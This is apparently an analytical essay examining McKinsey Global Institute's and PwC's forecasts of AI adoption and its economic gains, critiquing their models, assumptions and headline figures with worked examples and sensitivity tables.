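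The next revision, *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), covered only the United States and estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of working hours there. Ozimek (2025), in *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*, reported that AI agents accounted for 44 of the 57 percentage points, leaving 13 for robots, and that the estimate depended on companies redesigning their work around the technology. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that MGI stressed the figure was "not a forecast of job losses".

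The 57% covers only the United States, so it is comparable to the American figure of 46% from 2017, not the global 49%. That is an increase of 11 points over nearly nine years. But 57% is below the 60% to 70% estimated in 2023, even though AI improved enormously between mid-2023 and late 2025 and the estimate should have gone up. Geography can explain a little of the discrepancy, since the American figure was three points below the global one in 2017. If the same gap still held, 57% for the United States would correspond to about 60% for the world, which is the bottom of the 2023 range and still shows no increase. MGI must have measured something different or judged the technology more strictly. The three shares therefore don't form a consistent series, and neither do the results of McKinsey's adoption surveys.

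In 2023, MGI estimated that generative AI alone could add 0.1% to 0.6% a year to labour productivity growth, The Hindu reported. This doesn't replace the earlier estimate of 0.8% to 1.4%, which covered automation of every kind. MGI's new range for all automation technologies together ran from well under one percentage point a year to more than three, depending on how quickly companies adopted them and whether workers used the freed time for other work. MGI kept its assumption about displaced workers, but its new range was much wider.

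### How wide the error range should have been

Between 2017 and 2023, the central date for automating half of today's work moved ten years earlier, from 2055 to 2045. The expected wait fell by 16 years, from 38 to 22, in little more than six years.

On a lenient reading, the first estimate was consistent with the new one. The central date moved ten years earlier, to 2045, which is within the original range of 2035 to 2075 and its 20-year margin of error. However, 2045 is itself a forecast, so this shows only that MGI's later view was compatible with its earlier one. The new early date of 2030 falls outside the original range.

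The miss on language is more serious, because MGI could compare that forecast with something that had happened. It had given 2027 as the earliest possible date, but later judged that the technology was there by 2023, only six years after the forecast. If the earliest date for such an important capability was four years too late, the early scenario as a whole was not early enough to serve as a limit. A wider range, with an early date around 2030 or before, would have been easier to defend in 2017.

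MGI moved the late end of its range from 2075 to 2060, a bigger change than at the early end. But better language technology is weak evidence of how long a hospital or a small manufacturer will take to buy a product that already works and pays for itself. MGI based its estimate of that delay on how earlier technologies spread, and the fastest of those reached half of their users in about a third of the time the slowest took.

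## Predicting how many companies will adopt: McKinsey's 2018 model

In 2017, MGI used the adoption curves of earlier technologies to estimate how fast automation would spread. *Notes from the AI frontier*, published in September 2018, instead modelled companies' decisions about AI. On average across its simulations, about 70% of companies would adopt at least one type of AI by 2030, up from 33% at the time, and about 35% would fully absorb all five types, up from 3%.

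The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, published an edition of this paper titled *Assessing the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). That edition's technical appendix contains the equation behind these figures and many of the equation's estimated numbers.

### Shares of the economy, not counts of companies

MGI wrote of "70 percent of companies", but explained in a footnote that its percentages are shares of economic activity, not of firms. In an economy of 100 companies where the 20 largest produce 70% of the output, the forecast would be exactly right if only those 20 adopted AI, even though they make up just 20% of companies.

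Few readers are likely to have known this. Harvard Business Review's *How competition is driving AI's rapid adoption*, a summary of the research that McKinsey also put on its own website, omits the footnote and gives the result only as "about 70% of companies". *Contrary to current fears, AI will create jobs and grow GDP*, on the technology site VentureBeat, also gives the date as 2020 instead of 2030.

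According to the footnote, the forecast gives large companies more weight. An employment-weighted adoption rate does too, so it is a better check on the forecast than a firm-weighted rate.

The model counted a company as an adopter even if it was only piloting one technology in one part of the business. Many companies would be somewhere between that and full absorption, so MGI also calculated a "total" absorption level that gave partial credit for partial use. This was forecast to reach 48% in 2030. The paper has three figures for that year (70%, 48% and 35%), and the 70% figure, which became famous, uses the loosest definition.

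### The equation

MGI estimated the model using two surveys from 2017: the AI survey from its June report and a McKinsey survey on digital technology that 1,619 executives and senior managers answered that summer. MGI combined computer vision with language processing, leaving four groups of technologies, and estimated a separate equation for each.

In MGI's model, a company's chance of adopting a technology depends mainly on the share of its rivals that already use it, its digital capabilities (such as cloud computing and big data), the other kinds of AI it already has, and the profit it expects. MGI also adjusted for size, region and industry.

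The equation is a *logit*, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, which measures how strongly that input counts, and adds the results to a constant to get a score, *z*. A second formula turns the score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of −2 gives 12% and a score of 2 gives 88%. However high or low the score, the probability stays between 0% and 100%. A change in the score affects the probability most when the score is near 0. Going from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 23 points, while going from 4 to 5 raises it by about one point.

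The next table applies MGI's published coefficients for machine learning to an imaginary company. It leaves out expected profit and treats the other inputs as shares from 0 to 1, an assumption made here for illustration.

| Input | Coefficient | Contribution if 40% of rivals have adopted | Contribution if 60% of rivals have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −6.95 | −6.95 | −6.95 |
| Rivals' adoption (0.4 or 0.6) | 5.01 | 2.00 | 3.01 |
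| Digital capabilities (0.6) | 2.88 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Other AI in use (0.6) | 3.31 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Score | | −1.23 | −0.23 |
| Probability | | 23% | 44% |

The company is the same in both columns, with the same computers, staff and AI, but its chance of using machine learning nearly doubles because more of its competitors use it.

The adjustments for size and region are smaller. If the company in the last column had more than $1 billion in revenue, its probability would rise from 44% to 56%. If it were in Europe, the probability would be 35%.

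Expected profit has a coefficient of only 0.02, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero with much confidence. According to Harvard Business Review, pressure from competitors mattered about ten times as much as expected profit. Companies that respond to competitors are presumably worried about profit, but they may not expect it to rise. A bank, for example, may install a fraud detector mainly to avoid becoming the easiest bank to defraud.

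MGI's text introduces these coefficients as results for adoption, but the table's heading refers to absorption, so it is not entirely clear which decision they describe. If the heading is right, the 23% and 44% are the chances of using machine learning throughout the company, and the chances of trying it at all would be higher.

### Running the model forward to 2030

The surveys covered a single year, so MGI projected adoption from 2017 to 2030 one year at a time. It started with the companies that already had AI and used the equation to estimate how many more would adopt it in the next year. It added these to the total and counted them as rivals that had AI when it calculated the following year. MGI also allowed for the spread of other digital technologies, which it estimated from the digital survey.

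A simplified version shows how the feedback works. Suppose that 40 of 100 companies use machine learning and that the other 60 resemble the company in the table. The equation gives each of those 60 a 23% probability of adopting. If a quarter of this probability turns into actual adoption each year (an invented figure), 3.4% of all companies adopt in the first year. The probability then rises to 26% because more rivals use machine learning, and slightly more companies adopt in the second year even though fewer are left.

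The middle column of the next table continues this calculation. In the last column, the probability stays at 23%, as if further adoption by rivals added no pressure.

| Years from the start | Adoption if pressure from rivals keeps growing | Adoption if it stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 55% | 52% |
| 8 | 73% | 62% |
| 12 | 87% | 70% |

The columns hardly differ at first but are 17 points apart after 12 years, so a few years of data would not have been enough to tell which assumption was right.

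MGI assumed that the relationship it found in 2017 would stay the same. It acknowledged that this might be wrong, because the surveys covered only the early stage of AI and the advantage of moving first could fade as more companies caught up. It therefore wrote that its projection "may be seen as an upper bound".

MGI had good reason for the warning. It argued in the same paper that late adopters might gain little from AI because front-runners would already have taken the best opportunities. If so, the last third of companies would have much less reason to copy their rivals than the first third had.

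But the projection is an upper bound only if nothing else makes adoption easier. The model has no separate input for the price of AI or how hard it is to use, and neither survey could cover products that didn't exist yet. Cheap chatbots for office work arrived in late 2022. In McKinsey's own surveys, the share of respondents reporting adoption passed 70% in 2024, though those surveys didn't weight companies by economic activity.

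### Does competition really drive adoption?

MGI's evidence on rivalry comes from comparing companies at one point in time. Those whose competitors used machine learning were more likely to use it themselves. Competitive pressure could explain this, but so could shared circumstances. Banks all keep transaction records and suffer from fraud, so they would tend to adopt fraud detectors at about the same time even if none knew what the others were doing.

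If companies adopt because their rivals do, each new adopter prompts others to adopt, and they prompt more in turn. If companies adopt because their industry suits the technology, a new adopter has no effect on the rest, and the last column of the table above is closer to the truth. MGI's adjustment for industry removes some of this problem, but it can't remove differences within an industry, such as those between online retailers and corner shops, which both compete mostly with companies like themselves.

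The result for robotics, a group that includes robotic process automation, is harder to reconcile with MGI's account. The rivalry coefficient is −5.53, so companies were *less* likely to have the technology when more of their rivals did. The coefficient is almost five times its standard error (the usual measure of how far an estimate might be off by chance), so it is unlikely to be a fluke. On the same assumption about units as before, if the share of rivals with robots rose from 40% to 60%, a company that had a 50% chance of having them would then have a 25% chance.

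MGI nevertheless described rivalry as "a pervasive effect", especially visible in machine learning. The coefficients for the other two groups of technologies, 1.49 and 0.62, are positive but much smaller than machine learning's. The general claim that competition speeds up adoption therefore depends heavily on machine learning, one of the four groups.

Economic theory offers a possible reason for a negative effect, and MGI mentioned it when it introduced the equation. If a market has a fixed size, the first factory to cut its costs with robots can take customers from the others, leaving few for the tenth to take. The negative effect may also be a statistical artefact. The robotics equation includes large positive effects for car makers, chemical companies and electronics firms, whose rivals are also likely to have robots. These industry effects may have accounted for so much of the adoption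 that the estimated effect of rivalry had to be negative to compensate.

Either explanation makes the full-absorption forecast less convincing than the adoption forecast. A company counts as an adopter if it uses at least one type of AI, so the 70% adoption forecast could still hold if robotics grows slowly. But full absorption, which MGI expected to rise from 3% to 35% of companies, requires all five types, including robotic process automation.

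### What the starting point included

The surveys' averages for individual technologies were already high in 2017, because pilots counted as adoption.

| Technology | Share of companies that had adopted it, including pilots | Share of those adopters using it at scale across the company |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision and language processing | 43% | 7% |
| Virtual assistants | 41% | 10% |
| Machine learning | 40% | 15% |
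| Robotics | 31% | 10% |

About 6% of companies (15% of the 40%) were using machine learning at scale throughout the business. The share was only 9% under the looser test in MGI's June 2017 report, so most of the 40% must have been experimenting.

Counting pilots is reasonable when forecasting how many companies will try AI, but pilots are a poor measure of competitive pressure. A supermarket has little to fear from a rival that is testing a demand-forecasting program in one shop and may well abandon it. Including pilots in the starting figure also raises a year-by-year forecast in two ways, because the companies running them count both as adopters and as rivals that push others to adopt. If the simplified calculation above started at 20% instead of 40%, adoption would reach 55% after 12 years rather than 87%.

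The starting figures also don't quite fit together. MGI put the share of companies with at least one type of AI at 33%, but 43% had adopted computer vision or language processing, and the first share can't be smaller than the second. The most likely explanation is that the 43% describes the companies surveyed, while the 33% is an estimate for the whole world. The AI survey covered only digitally advanced countries, and MGI used national indicators such as internet use and research spending to extend its results to 41 countries. If so, the world figure depends on that adjustment as well as on what companies reported.

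To test for response bias, MGI compared the revenue and profits of companies that responded with those of companies that didn't, and found no significant difference. It also found that leaving out 122 respondents who gave nearly the same answer to every question didn't change the results. These checks make it less likely that careless answers skewed the results, but they can't rule out that early adopters were more likely to respond, since their profits may be similar to those of other companies.

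The profit figures have a similar weakness. MGI used executives' expectations of profit growth over the next three years, and an executive who has just approved an AI project has reason to be hopeful about it. To avoid mistaking this optimism for a cause of adoption, MGI predicted each company's expectations from its past profits, industry and country. This was sensible, although past profits didn't show whether AI would be profitable. The forecast doesn't depend much on expected profit, because MGI found that higher expectations raised adoption by only 3% to 5%. A large error here would therefore change the forecast less than a small error in the rivalry coefficient.

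### Faster than earlier technologies?

MGI reported that its new model projected faster adoption and absorption than the average of the historical curves it had used before. MGI gave two main reasons. AI has uses in areas that earlier digital technology had hardly reached, such as automating services. Early adopters can also take customers from their competitors, who then have to respond.

The paper's comparison with the web, mobile technology, cloud computing and big data supports this, at least for absorption. By 2017, companies had been using those technologies for about 10 to 25 years and had reached an average absorption level of 37%. MGI expected AI to reach the same level by 2027, after "roughly ten years".

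Counting from 2017 makes AI adoption look faster than it was. Banks and online shops had used machine learning for years by then, and MGI estimated that a third of the economy had already adopted some form of AI. A fairer comparison starts when each technology reaches 37%. MGI expected AI to go from 37% to 48% in three years, or nearly four points a year. It expected the older digital technologies to take until 2035 to reach 70%, which is less than two points a year. AI adoption is still about twice as fast on this measure.

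In its 70% adoption forecast, MGI allowed AI about 13 years to go from 33% to 70% of the economy. At the slow end of MGI's earlier curves, a technology took 16 years to reach half of its eventual users and 28 years to reach 90%. On a standard S-curve, a technology that slow would go from 33% to 70% of its eventual users in about eight and a half years.

If nearly every company eventually adopts AI, MGI's best-known adoption figure was slow by the standards of its own earlier curves. It looks faster only if many companies never adopt AI. For example, if adoption levels off at 75% of companies, the same slow technology would need almost 16 years to achieve the same rise in adoption.

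## From adoption to GDP: how McKinsey reached $13 trillion

To turn a forecast of how many companies will use AI into a forecast of how much more the world will produce, the McKinsey Global Institute identified seven channels through which AI could raise or lower output, estimated the size of each in 2030 and added them up.

MGI criticised earlier research for estimating only AI's gross potential and ignoring both the cost of introducing it and the losses of workers and companies that it displaces. MGI estimated a gross gain of 26% of output and, after subtracting costs and harms, a net gain of about 16%, or $13 trillion.

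### The seven channels

The table follows MGI's main chart, which gives every effect as a percentage of world output at the time of the study. One percent was about $0.8 trillion.

| Channel | Effect by 2030 (points) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Augmentation: extra labour and equipment for using AI | +3 | 3 |
| 2. Substitution: machines take over existing work | +11 | 14 |
| 3. Innovation: new and better products, wider sales | +24 | 38 |
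| Deduction for competition between companies | −17 | 21 |
| 4. Data flows between countries | +2 | 23 |
| 5. Reinvestment of the extra income | +3 | 26 (gross) |
| 6. Transition and implementation costs | −5 | 21 |
| 7. Other harms, such as unemployment | −4 | 17 |

The last line comes to 17 instead of MGI's 16 because the chart rounds each figure.

*Augmentation* covers the people and equipment that companies need in order to use AI. One of MGI's examples was Facebook's plan to increase its content moderators from 4,500 to 7,500. In McKinsey's surveys, AI made up only 10% to 20% of companies' digital investment, and MGI expected this share to grow.

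For *substitution*, MGI started from its 2017 automation research, whose midpoint scenario had machines taking over about 15% of the world's working time by 2030. In the new simulation, the share was two or three percentage points higher. MGI gave two possible reasons: the new model included competition between companies, and the survey behind it may have contained too many early adopters, which is a reason to distrust the higher figure.

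The 11 points also depend on displaced workers finding jobs elsewhere, as MGI's 2017 productivity estimate did. If machines took over 17% of today's work and the displaced workers all found equally productive work, output would rise by 17%. If those workers instead produced about two thirds as much as before, output would rise by about 11%. MGI's simulation is more complicated than this, but its result for substitution doesn't look excessive compared with its earlier work.

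MGI estimated the size of the *innovation* channel from its database of more than 400 business uses of AI, comparing how much these uses could save through efficiency with how much they could bring in through new products and wider sales. In the final figures, innovation is a little over twice as large as substitution. The database covered only deep learning, the type of machine learning behind most image recognition, while the adoption survey used elsewhere in the model also counted robots and office automation software.

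MGI set out its arithmetic for *data flows* step by step. It expected data crossing borders to add about 7% to world output by 2030. It linked a third of this data to online shopping and credited AI with 30% to 40% of digital commerce. For the other two thirds, it put AI's share at 35% to 40%. It then halved both results, because it expected AI absorption of only about 50% by 2030. With the middle of each range, the sum is:

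(1/3 × 35% × 50%) + (2/3 × 37.5% × 50%) ≈ 18%

18% of 7% ≈ 1.3%

MGI rounded up to reach 1.5%, which appears as 2 in its chart. Some of the inputs are also generous. For instance, the share for digital commerce draws on estimates of how much leading online retailers sell through recommendation software, and a small shop's website is unlikely to do as well. But halving this channel would lower the total by only about a percentage point.

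*Reinvestment* is the second round of gains. AI raises wages and profits, people and companies spend the extra money, and output rises again. A country loses part of this effect if the money goes abroad, but these losses cancel out worldwide. The extra spending raises output only if workers and machines are available to meet it, and otherwise it mostly raises prices.

The *transition costs* include severance pay, consultants' fees, recruitment and training. MGI estimated that people would need new skills for 2.5 tasks on average, so the cost of training and supporting them might last six months, whereas many other researchers assumed one month.

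Finally, MGI subtracted four points for *other harms*, mainly the effects of unemployment. People without work produce nothing, spend less and draw benefits.

Some of these deductions look too large. A laid-off cashier's lost wages and reduced shopping are partly the same loss. Unemployment benefit moves money from taxpayers to the cashier without reducing output by that amount, and a consultant's fee is a cost to one company and income to another. MGI acknowledged that the costs might not simply add up, because spending in one place can create value elsewhere. It also said that it hadn't measured every cost to society, which would make the deductions too small. These errors may partly offset each other, but nobody can tell from the published figures by how much.

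### How much innovation only moves sales between companies

The deduction for competition is larger than the final estimate. Without it, the net gain would be 33%, or about $27 trillion, instead of 16%.

MGI subtracted 17 of the 24 points of global innovation gains, or 71%, as sales that companies would take from one another. The remaining seven points are worth about $6 trillion. For example, if a bakery uses AI to design birthday cakes and sells $100 more of them a week, but $71 of that comes from customers who used to buy from another bakery in town, the town's bakeries together sell only $29 more.

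Some deduction is necessary because new products and services can take sales from existing ones. MGI mentioned Uber, which replaced many taxi rides, and Amazon, whose recommendations draw sales away from physical shops. Its results for individual companies reflect the same competition. Companies that fully absorb AI early could double their cash flow by 2030, while those that never adopt it or never fully absorb it could lose about 20% of theirs.

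The evidence for 71% is much weaker. According to the ITU edition, MGI's 2017 surveys suggested that "a substantial portion" of the innovation gains could consist of output moving between companies, and MGI described some of its other evidence as anecdotal. Executives would also struggle to estimate the proportion. The baker knows that cake sales have risen by $100 but usually can't tell whether a new customer would otherwise have gone to a competitor, baked at home or done without.

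The true share could be higher or lower. Even the $29 of new sales may replace other spending, since a family that spends more on cake may spend less at the cinema. MGI assumed that the whole economy could grow enough to pay for the new products. On the other hand, some inventions create markets that hardly existed before. MGI's example was the compact steam engine, which led to a boom in rail and sea travel, and most of those passengers can't have come from rival railways.

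The next table changes the deduction and keeps everything else as MGI had it.

| Share of innovation gains taken from other companies | Deduction (points) | Net gain by 2030 | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 21% | $17 trillion |
| 58% | 14 | 19% | $15 trillion |
| 71% (MGI's figure) | 17 | 16% | $13 trillion |
| 83% | 20 | 13% | $11 trillion |
| 100% | 24 | 9% | $7 trillion |

A three-point difference in either direction changes the total by more than $2 trillion. MGI had only a rough idea of how much business AI would move between companies, so it should have given a range at least that wide for the total.

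In reality, the other figures would change too. In MGI's adoption model, companies adopt AI largely because their rivals have it. If AI took more sales from companies without it, they would have a stronger reason to adopt it, so a larger deduction might come with faster adoption.

### What the 16% is a percentage of

MGI's 16% is $13 trillion as a share of global output at the time of its study, about $81 trillion. The same $13 trillion is less than 12% of the roughly $112 trillion that PwC expected for 2030 without AI. This lower percentage is the figure comparable to PwC's "up to 14%", as reported by the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2018).

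MGI also expressed the gain as additional growth of about 1.2% a year. This is the steady rate that produces a 16% increase over the twelve years from 2018 to 2030:

1.16^(1/12) − 1 ≈ 1.2%

But the 1.2% and the $13 trillion agree only if the world economy doesn't grow for any other reason. Suppose output would rise from $81 trillion to $112 trillion without AI, or about 2.7% a year. To reach $125 trillion instead, it would have to grow by about 3.7% a year, so AI would contribute a little over 0.9 points. If AI added 1.2 points a year to normal growth, the gain in 2030 would be about $17 trillion.

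Someone who checks MGI's estimate in 2030 will therefore have to choose between two targets. The dollar figure is the easier one to reach.

As in 2017, MGI compared its estimate with those for steam engines and information technology, and added one for industrial robots, 0.4% a year. Even 0.9% a year would be well above the highest of these, 0.6%. MGI cautioned that the comparison gives only a broad sense of scale, because AI is a family of technologies. The older figures also measure productivity, while MGI's measures total output.

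### Why an early test is nearly impossible

MGI expected the gains to accelerate. Its chart shows a net gain of only about 1% by 2023, which leaves about 15 of the 16 percentage points for the following seven years. That is an extra 0.2% a year until 2023 and 2% a year from then until 2030. This roughly tenfold increase is far more than the "three or more times" in MGI's text.

The rise comes late because companies pay for new systems and training before they benefit from them. Most companies also adopt AI late, once competition forces them to and they have the skills to use it well.

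MGI's estimate implied that world output in 2023 would be only 1% higher than if AI added nothing. The pandemic had reduced world output by about three times as much in 2020 alone, so no plausible growth figure for 2023 could have disproved either MGI's estimate or the view that AI would add nothing.

The two views soon diverge. If the remaining gain arrived at an even pace, it would reach about 7% of output by 2026. A steepening curve would give a lower figure, and MGI asked readers to look at the curve's shape rather than its values for single years. Still, a gain close to zero in 2026 would be much harder to reconcile with the estimate than the same result in 2023, because nearly all of the gain would have to come in the last four years of the forecast.

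Evidence from companies can help before national statistics do, though it can be just as ambiguous. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that AI adoption at large companies listed on the American stock market had more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. Where AI was deeply integrated into the business, profitability followed a J-curve, falling at first and rising later, but there was little effect on productivity. The initial fall in profitability fits MGI's account of costs that come before benefits. The productivity result is also consistent with that account, but it is equally consistent with AI having a small lasting effect.

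MGI's historical examples raise another doubt about its timing. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam didn't match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. Electricity spread widely through businesses and homes only after 1915. Both cases make a slow start for AI more believable, but they also suggest that a slow start can last for decades, longer than the five to ten years MGI expected for AI.

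The inputs to the $13 trillion estimate are easier to check than the total. MGI expected companies' total absorption of AI to reach 48% by 2030, and in one of its calculations AI's share of digital investment rises from about 10% to 35%. Surveys can track both from year to year. If they fall far short, the estimate will lose its basis long before anyone can measure the output.

### How the total responds to adoption

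MGI tested how much its result depends on the adoption forecast. When it raised adoption and absorption by a tenth, so that total absorption in 2030 was 53% instead of 48%, the net gain rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about $1.1 trillion. This means that 10% more absorption produces about 9% more output gain. If this ratio holds for larger changes, absorption of 36% would reduce the gain to about 12.5%, or $10 trillion.

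The deduction for competition matters slightly more. Changing it by a tenth moves the total by 1.7 points. MGI based its adoption forecast on two surveys and a set of equations, but had far less support for the deduction.

The total also depends on where AI spreads, so it could be wrong even if the adoption equation is right. MGI expected net gains of 20% to 25% in the leading countries, most of them rich, but only about 5% to 15% in developing ones. High wages give companies more reason to replace labour with machines, and poorer countries can often grow by copying methods that already work elsewhere. According to MGI, national conditions such as skills, research and flexible labour markets influence the outcome about as much as companies' own decisions.

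### MGI's stated limits

MGI used the same survey data to forecast adoption and to estimate augmentation, substitution, innovation and transition costs. It was concerned that the surveys contained too many early adopters, so it told readers to treat the output estimate, like the adoption forecast, as an upper bound.

That instruction is hard to reconcile with how MGI presented the number. The $13 trillion is the gain at the average level of adoption across its simulations, and readers would naturally take an average to be the middle of a range. The figure can be both an average and a ceiling, because if every simulation uses the same skewed survey, the average will be too high as well. But then MGI should have described the headline figure as a ceiling, and it gave no lower central estimate.

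The $13 trillion estimate could be too low. MGI noted that adoption could be faster than it expected if nimble new companies joined the race, and some of its deductions may be too large. "Upper bound" is therefore best read as a warning about the survey, not as a strict limit.

The model also has no full equilibrium, meaning that prices, wages and trade don't all adjust to one another until supply matches demand. Suppose supermarkets replace half their cashiers with machines. The cashiers look for work in cafés and warehouses, and wages there fall. Lower wages make machines less attractive to those employers, so automation slows. Groceries also become cheaper, which leaves shoppers more money to spend in the cafés. MGI left out much of this feedback because it estimated its channels largely one by one and added the results. It acknowledged that capturing such feedback would require a "more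 complete and robust macroeconomic simulation".

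## Other routes to a total: PwC, Accenture, IDC and sums of use cases

The best-known rival estimate, PwC's 2017 figure of $15.7 trillion, came from the kind of simulation that MGI lacked, a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model. PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains how the firm reached that figure.

The model's inputs were how much AI would raise workers' productivity and how much more attractive it would make the things people buy. In the 2030 results, productivity accounts for $6.6 trillion of the gain and consumer demand for $9.1 trillion.

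### Productivity, with computers standing in for AI

PwC first estimated how much more workers produce when their employers buy more AI. No data series on AI purchases existed, so it used the stock of software, databases, computers and machinery, mostly from 1997 to 2015. For each region it estimated an *elasticity*, the percentage by which productivity rises when this stock per worker grows by 1%. PwC adjusted for differences in education, research spending and other equipment.

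The estimated elasticity was 0.51 for North America, 0.21 for northern Europe and 0.94 for China. If AI per worker grew by 20%, productivity would rise by about 10% in North America and 19% in China.

PwC then estimated how much AI per worker would grow by 2030. Part of the growth continued the past trend in spending, and the rest came from automation. PwC assumed that companies would eliminate every existing job with a probability of automation above 70%, keep the others, and spend part of the saved wages on more AI. Frey and Osborne had used the same threshold, but only to label jobs as high risk.

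The stand-in for AI is the weakest part of this method. It included payroll programs from 1999 and much ordinary machinery. PwC acknowledged that the method works only if AI affects productivity in the same way as the other technologies in the group. Modern AI may well do more for a company than payroll software did, but data from 1997 to 2015 can't show whether it does.

Some of the estimates were also very uncertain. The North American elasticity for health, education and public services was 0.73, but it was not statistically significant even at PwC's loosest threshold. PwC used it anyway because it considered an uncertain estimate a better guess than zero. This is reasonable for a single industry, but PwC also replaced negative estimates with zero while keeping the positive ones, which pushes the average up. Only two of the 35 industry estimates were negative, so the effect on the total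 was probably small.

These inputs raised North American labour productivity by 57% by 2030, before the CGE model made any adjustments. In the final results, productivity adds only 6.7% to the region's output. Job losses and changes in prices and trade inside the model must therefore have cancelled most of the direct effect, which makes the published total hard to check from outside.

### What the $9.1 trillion from consumers depends on

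For the consumer half, PwC worked with the German research organisation Fraunhofer to collect nearly 300 uses of AI and score them from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The economic model used three of the criteria, which were how much AI could personalise a product, improve its quality and save the customer time. A call centre that treats every caller alike scored 5 for personalisation, because it had the most room to change. Health, education and other services averaged 4.3, and energy and mining 1.0.

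A score is not yet an amount of money. To convert the personalisation scores, PwC took a consumer survey by Deloitte, another large accounting and consulting firm, in which people were willing to pay 25% more on average for a personalised product. A score of 5 earned the full premium and a score of 1 earned nothing, with a curve in between. The simplest curve of the kind PwC describes is:

premium = 25% × ((score − 1) / 4)²

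A product scoring 3 would gain about 6% in value to the customer, and one scoring 4.3 about 17%. PwC then treated the extra value as if shops had begun to stock a wider variety of goods, because economists had already studied how new brands affect spending in American cities.

Personalisation supplies about half of the consumer gain, or more than $4 trillion. That is a large sum to base on what shoppers say they would pay for personalised clothes, holidays and soft drinks. The highest scores went to a sector that includes schools and hospitals, where many people pay nothing. The premium may also depend on personalised goods being unusual. Someone might pay 25% extra for made-to-measure shoes today, but probably not once every shoe shop offers them.

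Quality accounts for nearly all of the rest, and time savings add almost nothing. PwC found little research to help it convert these scores, so it asked its own British economists for the smallest effect on consumers that they considered reasonable.

Better products do not automatically raise output, because a shopper who pays $125 for a personalised shirt instead of $100 for a plain one has $25 less to spend on something else. PwC recognised this and relied on a second step, in which popular products raise profits, profits attract new companies, and competition lowers prices, so people can buy more. Most of the $9.1 trillion comes from this step.

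It works only if newcomers can enter a market as easily as they could in 2017. PwC warned that they might not, because established companies could keep exclusive control of their data. The warning deserved more prominence, because a company needs data about its customers to personalise anything, and established companies have most of it.

PwC tested how the total responds to three changes. If companies took until 2040 to reach the level of adoption PwC expected by 2030, the gain in 2030 would fall to $11.2 trillion. A later and steeper S-curve gave $14.2 trillion, and a 35% smaller effect on quality gave $15.2 trillion. Because PwC did not vary the premium for personalisation, the elasticities or the ease of starting a company, a plausible lower limit could be well below $11.2 trillion.

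### Why China gets almost half of the gain

The CGE model is built on tables that record what each industry buys from the others. If builders get more work, for example, they buy more steel and insurance, and steelmakers then need more electricity. PwC grouped the world into seven regions and seven industries to keep the model manageable.

| Region | Gain from productivity | Gain from consumer demand | Total gain in 2030 | In dollars |
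|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.3% | 12.8% | 26.1% | $7.0 trillion |
| North America | 6.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | $3.7 trillion |
| Southern Europe | 4.1% | 7.5% | 11.5% | $0.7 trillion |
| Developed Asia | 3.9% | 6.5% | 10.4% | $0.9 trillion |
| Northern Europe | 2.3% | 7.6% | 9.9% | $1.8 trillion |
| Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5.6% | $1.2 trillion |
| Latin America | 1.7% | 3.7% | 5.4% | $0.5 trillion |

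China's high elasticity is one reason for its large gain. PwC explained the elasticity as catching up, since good technology makes more difference where workers produce little. China also had less competition between companies, so each new company lowered prices by more, and it could export its AI-enhanced products.

The evidence for China was thin, however. PwC had no automation data for the country and used South Korea's instead, because it expected the potential for automation to be low in both, though for different reasons. The evidence for Latin America was weaker. The automation data came from Chile, which produces 5% of the region's output, and the elasticity came from 12 observations for Argentina.

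The total may be too low in one respect. For lack of data, PwC assumed that companies in Africa, Oceania and much of Asia, including India, would adopt no AI. The 5.6% forecast for these regions comes entirely from trade with countries that do adopt it.

Among industries, health, education and other public and personal services gain the most, at 21%. Retail, hotels and restaurants gain 15%, and transport and finance about 10%. PwC's ranking differs from MGI's June 2017 survey, which put health care and education near the bottom for AI use. Both could be right if the industries that used AI least had the most left to gain, but PwC's leading sector would then have to change faster than most.

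### PwC and MGI on the same baseline

PwC's 14% and MGI's 16% are percentages of different amounts, so the table below shows both gains as percentages of the same baselines. For 2030 output without AI, it uses the $114 trillion in PwC's technical report, slightly more than the rounded 14% implies.

| | PwC | MGI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in 2030 | $15.7 trillion | $13 trillion |
| As a share of output in 2018 ($81 trillion) | 19% | 16% |
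| As a share of output expected in 2030 without AI ($114 trillion) | 14% | 11% |

PwC's forecast gain is about a fifth larger than MGI's on either baseline. The two forecasts are fairly close for something so uncertain, but the firms measured different things, so the closeness gives little reason to trust either one more.

MGI and PwC calculated their totals differently. MGI subtracted about $7 trillion for transition costs and other harms, while PwC's inputs included no deduction for severance pay or retraining. Before these deductions, MGI's gain was $21 trillion, a third more than PwC's. The two also divided the gains differently. MGI expected about $9 trillion from machines taking over existing work, while PwC expected only $6.6 trillion from all productivity effects. PwC expected more from new and better products, at $9.1 trillion compared with MGI's figure of about $6 trillion after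 its deduction for competition.

The two firms' totals are close only because large differences cancel out, so their agreement is no reason to trust either total. Both firms also relied on their own specialists' judgement of what AI could do for business, so they could easily have been too optimistic in the same way.

Other forecasters were much less optimistic than PwC and MGI. PwC's review of earlier research includes a 2016 Facebook-funded study by the economic consultancy Analysis Group. The study estimated AI's effect at a total of $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years, or an average of less than $0.3 trillion a year.

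### PwC's new model for 2035

"Value in motion", PwC's 2025 successor, has a similar headline figure of up to 15 percentage points, but PwC based it on assumptions about how much more productive a company becomes when it adopts AI, and how many new tasks people take on for every ten that AI takes over. The new model has no separate gain from personalised or better products, which supplied 58% of the total in the 2017 estimate.

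| Scenario | Assumed productivity gain from adopting AI | New human tasks for every ten automated | Extra world output by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Based Transformation | 33% | 12 | Up to 15 points |
| Tense Transition | 17% | 10 | 8 points |
| Turbulent Times | 1% | 8 | 1 point |

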